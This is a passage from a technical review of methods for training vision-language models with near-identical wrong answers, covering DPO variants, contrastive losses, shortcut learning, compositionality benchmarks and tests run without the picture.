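$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_k h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

The model predicts each token of the two texts from the internal states $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$. For a near copy of the same length, the two sums are almost equal, so the score is close to zero, which is about the highest it can be for two sums of the same size. A one-word edit produces similar internal states, but two differently worded refusals can too, so the findings are compatible.

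Razin and colleagues recommend removing the training pairs whose two responses are most similar. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores raised refusal rates more than changing the loss did. This recommendation is hard to follow with soft negatives because they are supposed to be similar to the positives, so the protection has to come from the loss.

### Ways to protect the correct text

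One remedy adds the ordinary next-token loss on the correct text to DPO. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the correct text becomes less probable than it was before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - \lambda \max(0, -r(y^+))\big)$$

Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

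*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how much suppressing the false text can lower the loss. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the false text's current probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. If the two are weighted equally, the mixture can't fall below half the original probability, so beyond some point the model can lower the loss only by making the correct text more likely.

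Here is how these losses score the outcomes in the magnet example, with $\lambda = 5$ for DPO-Positive:

| Loss | Before training | A: correct text rises | B: correct text falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DPO + next-token loss | 1.90 | 1.38 | 2.48 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

All three alternatives rank outcome B below doing nothing. But Cho and colleagues point out that DPO-Positive can still reach a low loss by suppressing the false text. In outcome B, once the probability of the false text drops below about 0.003, the loss is lower than before training, even though the correct text is still at half its original probability. A larger $\lambda$ makes this harder.

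They also criticise the added next-token loss because, with common settings, its push on the correct text is at least ten times as strong as DPO's and can move the model far from where it started. In practice, both remedies seem to work. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise, DPO lowered the probability of both texts, while DPO-Positive and three other losses with explicit terms for the correct text consistently raised its probability.

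HALVA and *CO2Sum* apply the loss only to the changed tokens. This removes the cause that Yuan and colleagues identified, because the loss no longer pushes the probability of the shared ending in opposite directions. Training can still change the probability of those words through the network's shared parameters. HALVA's KL term guards against this by keeping correct responses about as probable as they were before training.

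### A limit on suppressing the false text

A bounded margin is closest to the idea of a soft negative. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply the false text's reward by a factor that shrinks once the margin reaches a target, which grows with the length of the two texts. In their experiments the factor stayed between 0.3 and 0.95, so the penalty on the false text weakened but never reached zero.

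ACPO was compared with DPO on two InternVL3 models, using 320,000 pairs of responses. On POPE, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern (88.8, 86.9 and 89.3).

Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to likelihood displacement, but their measurements don't fully support this. With DPO, the reward of the correct text rose, then fell to about +2. A positive reward means that the correct text was still more probable than before training, so there was no displacement overall by Razin and colleagues' definition. ACPO kept the reward near +10 with a similar gap between the two texts. The limit preserved more of the correct text's probability, but this doesn't establish that losing that probability caused the errors on POPE.

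### Keeping the false text in a separate part

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid pairs in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (DCD). They train two copies of LLaVA-1.5's connector, one on correct responses and the other on hallucinated ones, both with the ordinary next-token loss. The rest of the model stays frozen, so learning the false responses can't lower the probability of the correct ones.

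The model uses both copies when it writes. For each possible next word, it computes a score $s^+$ with the first copy and $s^-$ with the second, and combines them:

$$s = (1+\alpha)\,s^+ - \alpha\,s^-$$

For the picture of two dogs, the model prefers "three" (0.50) to "two" (0.30). If the copy trained on hallucinations gives "three" 0.80 and "two" 0.10, contrasting the two models with $\alpha = 1$ makes "two" almost three times as probable as "three". The drawback is that both the model and the copy have to process every word.

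Chen and colleagues compared DCD with DPO on four collections of correct and hallucinated responses. SEED-Bench tests general ability, and the POPE column gives accuracy with the hardest choice of absent objects.

| Training data | SEED-Bench, DPO / DCD | POPE, DPO / DCD | MMHal-Bench replies with a hallucination, DPO / DCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 57.4 / 58.6 | 77.8 / 83.5 | 65% / 69% |
| BPO | 54.5 / 58.6 | 82.7 / 83.7 | 64% / 60% |
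| RLAIF-V | 57.4 / 58.6 | 82.2 / 83.2 | 66% / 69% |
| VLFeedback | 56.9 / 58.6 | 73.6 / 83.5 | 68% / 70% |

Before training, the model scored 58.6 on SEED-Bench and 83.5 on POPE, and 70% of its MMHal-Bench replies contained a hallucination. DCD therefore preserves general ability almost perfectly but usually reduces hallucination very little on these measures. It did better on the easier versions of POPE, gaining up to two points. DPO reduced hallucination in open-ended replies more than DCD did on three of the four collections.

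DPO's worst POPE result looks like overcorrection. Its accuracy of 73.6% and F1 of 64.5 imply that the model confirmed only about 48% of the objects present and almost never reported an absent one. One reply also suggests damage to fluency, because the DPO-trained model questioned itself and switched into Japanese. Chen and colleagues attribute this to likelihood displacement, though a single example can't show the cause.

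DCD gained more from the false responses than from the correct ones. With the BPO data, training only the copy for correct responses raised F1 on POPE from 83.6 to 84.2, while training only the copy for hallucinations raised it to 85.1. Using both also gave 85.1. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model had already seen plenty of correct answers in earlier training.

### Leaving the model's weights alone

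*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) trains a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors placed before the user's question. "Soft" here means that the prompt consists of adjustable numbers instead of words, and is unrelated to soft negatives. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the prompt has 40 vectors, and the number of parameters trained is about 0.009% of the model's total. Removing the prompt restores the original model exactly.

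The contrastive part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\text{CE}(a) + \mu\,\text{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\text{CE}(h) + \beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

CE is the next-token loss averaged over an answer's tokens. Here $a$ is "I don't know", $f$ is the correct answer and $h$ is a hallucinated one. The weight $\mu$ rises during training, so training tunes the prompt first to abstain and then to answer. A second loss trains the prompt on correct answers to 27,000 trivia questions.

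Minimising the term $-\lambda\,\text{CE}(h)$ performs gradient ascent on the cross-entropy of $h$, which made summarisers incoherent at higher weights. Here $\lambda$ is as high as 1, and the method relies on the KL term and frozen weights to limit this effect on fluency.

The effect on hallucination was mostly small. Gemma's rate fell on all five question collections, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's rate fell from 52.0% to 41.3% on WebQuestions, a collection of real search queries, but rose by about one point on two other collections. On one of those two, the share of "I don't know" answers also fell from 6.3% to 1.3%, although the method is supposed to encourage abstention.

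Removing the KL terms raised Gemma's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 65.9% to 69.6%, which is worse than the 67.7% without any prompt. The test has only 217 questions, so these differences amount to about eight and four answers, respectively. Siddiqui and colleagues compared their method only with written prompts, so how it compares with DPO is unknown.

### HALVA against a newer embedding method

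By 2026, some methods that contrast embeddings had better published results than HALVA. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) introduced INFUSE, which trains in two stages. The first stage pulls a picture's embedding towards the average embedding of 100 partly masked versions of the picture. This stage also pulls the embedding of the model's own response towards that of a correct response and away from those of hallucinated ones. The second stage matches pictures with captions and adds the next-token loss.

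INFUSE's first stage resembles SNSE-CoT, which also uses the generated text as the anchor. But INFUSE specifies how the loss reaches the generator. It keeps the generated words fixed and sends the gradient through the decoder's internal states.

Sarker and colleagues compare INFUSE with HALVA only on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading pictures, using HALVA's published scores. Overall accuracy is 49.7% for INFUSE and 49.1% for HALVA, but the HALVA figure matches its 13-billion-parameter version, while INFUSE used a 7-billion-parameter model. AMBER allows a better comparison because both papers report the same baseline scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

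| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| HALVA | 32.2% | 53.0% |
| INFUSE, first stage only | 32.5% | 52.3% |
| INFUSE, both stages | 28.2% | 61.1% |

The first stage of INFUSE performs about as well as HALVA, and INFUSE's lead over HALVA comes from its second stage. That stage includes ordinary training on correct responses, so the lead isn't evidence that contrasting embeddings works better than contrasting probabilities. The two methods also used different training data.

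Sarker and colleagues compared INFUSE with DPO on the same data, using the newer LLaVA-1.6. DPO lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 48.6% to 41.4%, but coverage fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. INFUSE lowered the hallucination rate to 24.3% and raised coverage to 68.1%.

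## What models learn from near-identical wrong answers

A contrastive loss falls when a model rejects a near-identical wrong answer, however it does so. The model may have compared the text with the picture and found the mistake, but it may also have learned which words tend to occur in wrong answers, or that any edited text is wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers need tests on which these shortcuts fail.

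Chodavarapu's *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* is a detailed test of this kind. It compares models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2.

### Two wrong answers for every question

The study uses CompHall, a collection of 2,860 multiple-choice questions about pictures, with 1,996 for training and 423 for testing. Each question has a near negative, which usually changes one element of the correct answer, and a far negative, which differs from it more.

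| Type | Question | Correct | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where is the person relative to the car? | right of | left of | above |
| Attribute | What colour is the handle? | blue | green | orange |
| Counting | How many cars are there? | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Part–whole | How are the man and the pants related? | The man is wearing the pants | The pants are wearing the man | The man is wearing the Wii remote |

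A program wrote the questions from existing labels, and nobody checked them by hand.

The score $s$ of an answer is the average log-probability of its tokens, given the picture and the question. With $s^+$ for the correct answer and $s_1^-$ and $s_2^-$ for the wrong ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -s^+ + \frac{0.5}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\max(0,\; 0.5 - s^+ + s_k^-) \;-\; 0.3\,\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s_1^-}+e^{s_2^-}}$$

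The first term is ordinary next-token training on the correct answer. The second is a one-sided margin loss, which reaches zero once the correct answer's tokens are on average about 1.65 times as probable as the wrong answer's. With this term alone, the wrong answers would be soft negatives. But the third term, which ranks the three answers, has no such cutoff, so the wrong answers are hard negatives under the full loss.

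Chodavarapu trained most versions with three random seeds and tested the models with both the real picture and a plain gray image. Accuracy with the gray image, called blind accuracy, measures how much a model can get right from the text alone. Chodavarapu also trained some versions on only some types of question to find out which types mattered.

### A first version that scored the wrong tokens

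The first version of the loss averaged over every position in the sequence, and 96.7% of these were image placeholders. The scores of correct and wrong answers therefore differed by only 0.004 on average, so the contrastive terms provided almost no training signal.

Overall scores on CompHall barely changed after this training, so they didn't show the damage. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 48.5% to 49.2%, and LLaVA-NeXT fell from 53.0% to 52.5%. But on CV-Bench, an independent test with different pictures and question writers, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on counting questions fell from 63.1% to 12.6%, well below the 23% expected from guessing. The same model had learned to answer from the wording, as it scored 98.4% with the picture and 99.2% without it on 500 extra part–whole questions in CompHall's format.

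Six untrained models, including three more recent ones, scored between 66% and 95% on these questions even without the picture. A model can reject a wrong answer such as "the pants are wearing the man" from the text alone.

### How much the wrong answers added

The corrected loss scores only the answer tokens. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on CompHall after one training run with each combination of terms.

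| Training | With the picture | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 39.2% |
| Correct answers only | 51.3% | 45.2% |
| plus the margin term | 51.8% | 45.4% |
| plus the ranking term | 52.7% | 45.6% |
| Full loss | 51.5% | 45.2% |

The model trained with the margin term answered two more of the 423 questions correctly than the model trained on the correct answers alone. The model trained with the full loss answered one more, so the wrong answers made no measurable difference in either case. One reason may be that 47.5% of the answer pairs satisfied the margin before training, so the margin term was zero for them.

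It is also doubtful that training on the correct answers improved LLaVA-1.5's use of the picture, because its score rose 2.8 points with the picture and 6.0 points without it. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 38.3% to 48.5%, far more than any of the training did.

After training with the full loss, the model did no better on spatial questions with the picture than without it. Over three seeds, it scored 47.3% with the picture and 48.0% without it. The untrained model scored 41.2% with the picture and 32.4% without it.

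LLaVA-1.5 could have improved on left/right questions by learning to prefer the words "left" and "right", one of which was the correct answer in about three quarters of the spatial training questions. A model that chose between those two words by chance would get about half of the left/right questions right. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these questions rose from 41.7% to 52.4%, while its accuracy on above/below questions fell from 39.0% to 35.0%. There were only 41 above/below questions, so that drop could be chance. Chodavarapu did not test this explanation.

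The other two families behaved differently. LLaVA-NeXT improved from 53.0% to 59.8% with the picture and from 39.0% to 42.6% without it, so it did seem to make better use of the picture. Idefics2 hardly changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%. Neither family had a training run on the correct answers alone.

### Better spatial answers on an independent test

Results on CV-Bench are more favourable. Chodavarapu removed the pictures that CompHall also used, which left 555 two-option questions about spatial relations. The models answered each question twice, once with the options in each order, and the table shows the average.

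| Model | Before | All question types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Training on all types raised scores by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points. Accuracy without the picture stayed close to its level before training, so the models must have used the picture for most of these gains.

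The measured gains depend a good deal on the order of the answer options. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 60.0% to 66.7% in the benchmark's original order but fell from 55.1% to 54.9% when the options were reversed. Idefics2 gained less than a point in the original order and 11.3 points in the reversed one. Testing only the original order would have shown about twice LLaVA-1.5's average gain across the two orders, and almost no gain for Idefics2.

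Another experiment tested whether the models had learned only the direction words. One version of LLaVA-NeXT was trained on spatial questions whose answer was left or right, so "above" and "below" appeared only in wrong answers. Its accuracy on CV-Bench's above/below questions still rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. Training on above/below questions and testing on left/right ones gave a similar result. LLaVA-1.5 gained much less, 2.6 and 3.9 points in the two experiments.

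The same versions did no better than the untrained model on CompHall's own questions about directions they had not been trained on. Chodavarapu suggests that they had learned to reject words they had seen only in wrong answers. This shortcut doesn't help on CV-Bench, where both options come from the same pair of directions. LLaVA-NeXT seems to have learned both the shortcut and something about space.

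The improvement was also fairly narrow. On VSR, a test of true/false statements about spatial relations, only LLaVA-NeXT trained solely on spatial questions improved, by 3.1 points. LLaVA-1.5 trained on all question types lost 3 points and labeled over 90% of the statements true. Its counting accuracy on CV-Bench also fell, from 53.3% to 48.2%.

None of the CV-Bench runs used only the correct answers for training, so the spatial gains could come entirely from ordinary training on those answers, as the small CompHall gain for LLaVA-1.5 apparently did.

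### More absent objects affirmed

The results for hallucination are worse. Chodavarapu tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, using 444 questions for each way of choosing the absent objects. These are the results for absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training | "Yes" answers | Present objects affirmed, of 222 | Absent objects affirmed, of 222 |
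|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 166 | 25 |
| Correct answers only | 58.8% | 191 | 70 |
| Full loss, average of three seeds | 61.7% | 197 | 77 |

After training with the full loss, the model answered yes about three times as many absent objects. Most of the increase also occurred when the model was trained without the wrong answers, so contrasting against them isn't the main cause, but it didn't prevent the problem. HACL did reduce LLaVA's yes-bias. A likely reason is that HACL's false captions mention invented objects, while every CompHall question is about objects in the picture, so a model trained on CompHall never has to deny that something is there.

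The study also checked whether models hallucinate more on pictures whose compositional questions they get wrong. Across 200 pictures, the correlation between CompHall accuracy and false answers about objects was about −0.05, which does not support the idea that confusing positions, colours and counts causes object hallucination. But each picture had only about two CompHall questions and at most six about objects, which may be too few to detect a real link.

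All of these tests use fixed answers, so they don't measure what a model invents when it writes freely. The models are small by current standards, and their training used small add-on matrices and fewer than 2,000 questions. The margin has no upper limit, so the results don't test BML's interval.

### Rejecting harmless rewordings

A model that had learned what a text means would accept a rewording that keeps the meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this with hard positives, which are small edits that leave a caption true. They gave CLIP and seven versions of it trained on near copies a picture, its caption, a false edit and a harmless one. In one example, the scores for how well each caption fits the picture were:

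| Caption | CLIP | Trained on false edits | Trained on both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass (harmless) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on false edits put "brown" above "blue", as intended. But it put "chestnut" below both, and all three scores fell.

The next table gives results for 27,443 captions with a replaced word or phrase. In the first column, a picture counts as correct if the original caption outscores the false one. In the second, the harmless edit must also outscore the false one.

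| Model | Original beats false | Original and harmless edit both beat false |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2 on the stricter one, where SVLC falls behind CLIP. DAC-LLM and SVLC were both trained on captions with replaced phrases, the kind of edit used in this test. NegCLIP, which was trained on changes of word order, keeps most of its smaller lead over CLIP.

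Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every small edit makes the caption false. A model can therefore reduce the loss by detecting that a caption was edited, without determining whether the edit changed the meaning.

SNCSE and SNSE-CoT edit only the negatives, so a model can take the same shortcut of treating every edit as an error. BML wouldn't prevent this, but it might limit the harm. The model would need to lower an edited text's similarity by only 0.1, so a harmless rewording would stay fairly close to the original. The versions of CLIP in this test were trained without such a limit, so the idea remains untested.

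### Spotting the false caption without the picture

A model can also succeed because the false text looks wrong. Rule-made edits often leave grammatical clues, and Hsieh and colleagues measured how much these inflate the measured benefit of training. They trained CLIP on picture captions, with or without one kind of rule-made negative, then tested it on negatives of the same kind and on SugarCrepe, whose negatives ChatGPT wrote to sound natural.

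| Negatives in training | Rule-made test, without → with | SugarCrepe, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Added negation | 61.2% → 99.5% | No negation in the test |

About a fifth of the improvement remained on SugarCrepe. SNCSE uses only negation, so the negation result is the most relevant to it. The model became almost perfect at rejecting negated captions, but its scores on SugarCrepe's other types of negative changed by at most 0.5 points. It had probably learned to reject captions with "no" or "not", which did not help it find other errors.

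SugarCrepe has similar weaknesses. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a model to write captions, then had it choose between SugarCrepe's captions without seeing the pictures. It scored 82.4%, while CLIP scored 72.9% with the pictures. Length is one cue to the correct caption, because some negatives add an object to it, and a longer caption is usually less probable as a whole. LLaMA, a text-only language model, chose correctly for 92% of these by picking the more probable caption. Text cues helped less when the false caption replaced one object with another. On those, CLIP scored 90.9% and the best text-only result was 71.6%.

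Hsieh and colleagues filtered their captions so that a plausibility model and a grammar model could do no better than chance. But the filtering only removed cues that those two models used. When Udandarao and colleagues tried other text-only models, two from the grammar model's family scored about 68%, and a different one scored 79.5%. They recommend taking correct and false captions from the same source instead of relying on a filter. The same rule could improve training data, since many methods pair human-written captions with machine-written negatives.

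### Adding reworded positives

The direct way to keep a model from rejecting every edited caption is to train it on harmless edits too. Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one for each of 591,753 captions and trained CLIP on these along with the false edits. For replaced words, adding the harmless edits raised accuracy on the stricter test only from 55.7% to 58.0%, while people score 97%. Accuracy on the usual test fell from 73.9% to 69.0%, as one would expect if some of the earlier success came from detecting edits.

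Training on one kind of harmless edit did not protect against other kinds. A version trained only on swapped phrases scored 51.6% on replaced words. Ordinary paraphrases, which change much more of the wording, weren't a good substitute. On the stricter test, adding them to SVLC barely changed its score for replaced words (44.5% to 45.0%) and lowered its score for swapped words from 61.6% to 45.4%.

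*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) tests this requirement by adding a second correct caption in different words. For a picture of a dog chasing a cat, a model must rank both that description and "The cat is being chased by a dog" above "The cat is chasing the dog". Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found that DAC-LLM scored higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe's replaced words (89.4% to 80.0%) but lower when the second correct caption was included (53.7% to 69.5%).

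The CLIC method joins two pictures side by side and combines their captions. It makes the negative by swapping a word between the captions. If one picture shows a black dog and the other a red bus, the false caption has a red dog and a black bus. The false caption contains the same words as the correct one, so no single word distinguishes them. Each joined picture also has four correct captions, including one with the same sentences in the opposite order.

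CLIC scored 73.5% to 76.0% on the SugarCrepe++ examples with replaced words, depending on the training data, and improved ordinary image search. But on Winoground, where a model must match two pictures with two captions made of the same words, it got only 9.2% to 10.7% of the sets completely right, compared with 8.7% for CLIP.

*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a caption that a search model wrongly matched to a picture and corrects only the wrong detail. The corrected caption becomes the positive and the unedited one the negative. This reverses the usual roles, so a model can't do well by rejecting edited text. In the paper's tests, this method worked better than several other ways of making training examples and used at least 26% fewer artificial examples.

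Other researchers question whether models need near-identical wrong captions. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) trains CLIP-like models on the noun phrases in ordinary captions instead. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), adding more hard negatives made image search steadily worse when the vision encoder was frozen. The text encoder had to separate captions by details that the fixed image embeddings didn't capture.

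### Testing without the picture

A blind test, which withholds the visual input, is easy to run and would have exposed several of these problems early. Large models need this test too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On the test questions, it beat all the leading models they compared and outperformed radiologists by more than 10%.

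How testers run the blind test affects the result. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored lower when told to guess than when the prompt didn't mention that the picture was missing. Using a blank picture can also make the result misleading. On CV-Bench's counting questions, Chodavarapu's untrained models often answered "0", which was almost never correct, so their blind accuracy was below chance. This doesn't show that the questions require the picture.

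Testing a model without the images, and without training it on the benchmark, also misses what it could learn from the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every question. On CV-Bench, its score rose from 47.3% to 60.3%. In one set of questions about which object is closer, 64 questions mentioned books, and books were the answer to 60 of them.

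This shows why a model should be tested without the picture or video after training as well as before. It doesn't explain LLaVA-NeXT's spatial gains, because that model never trained on CV-Bench's questions and stayed close to chance without the picture. But when Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as another benchmark, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.
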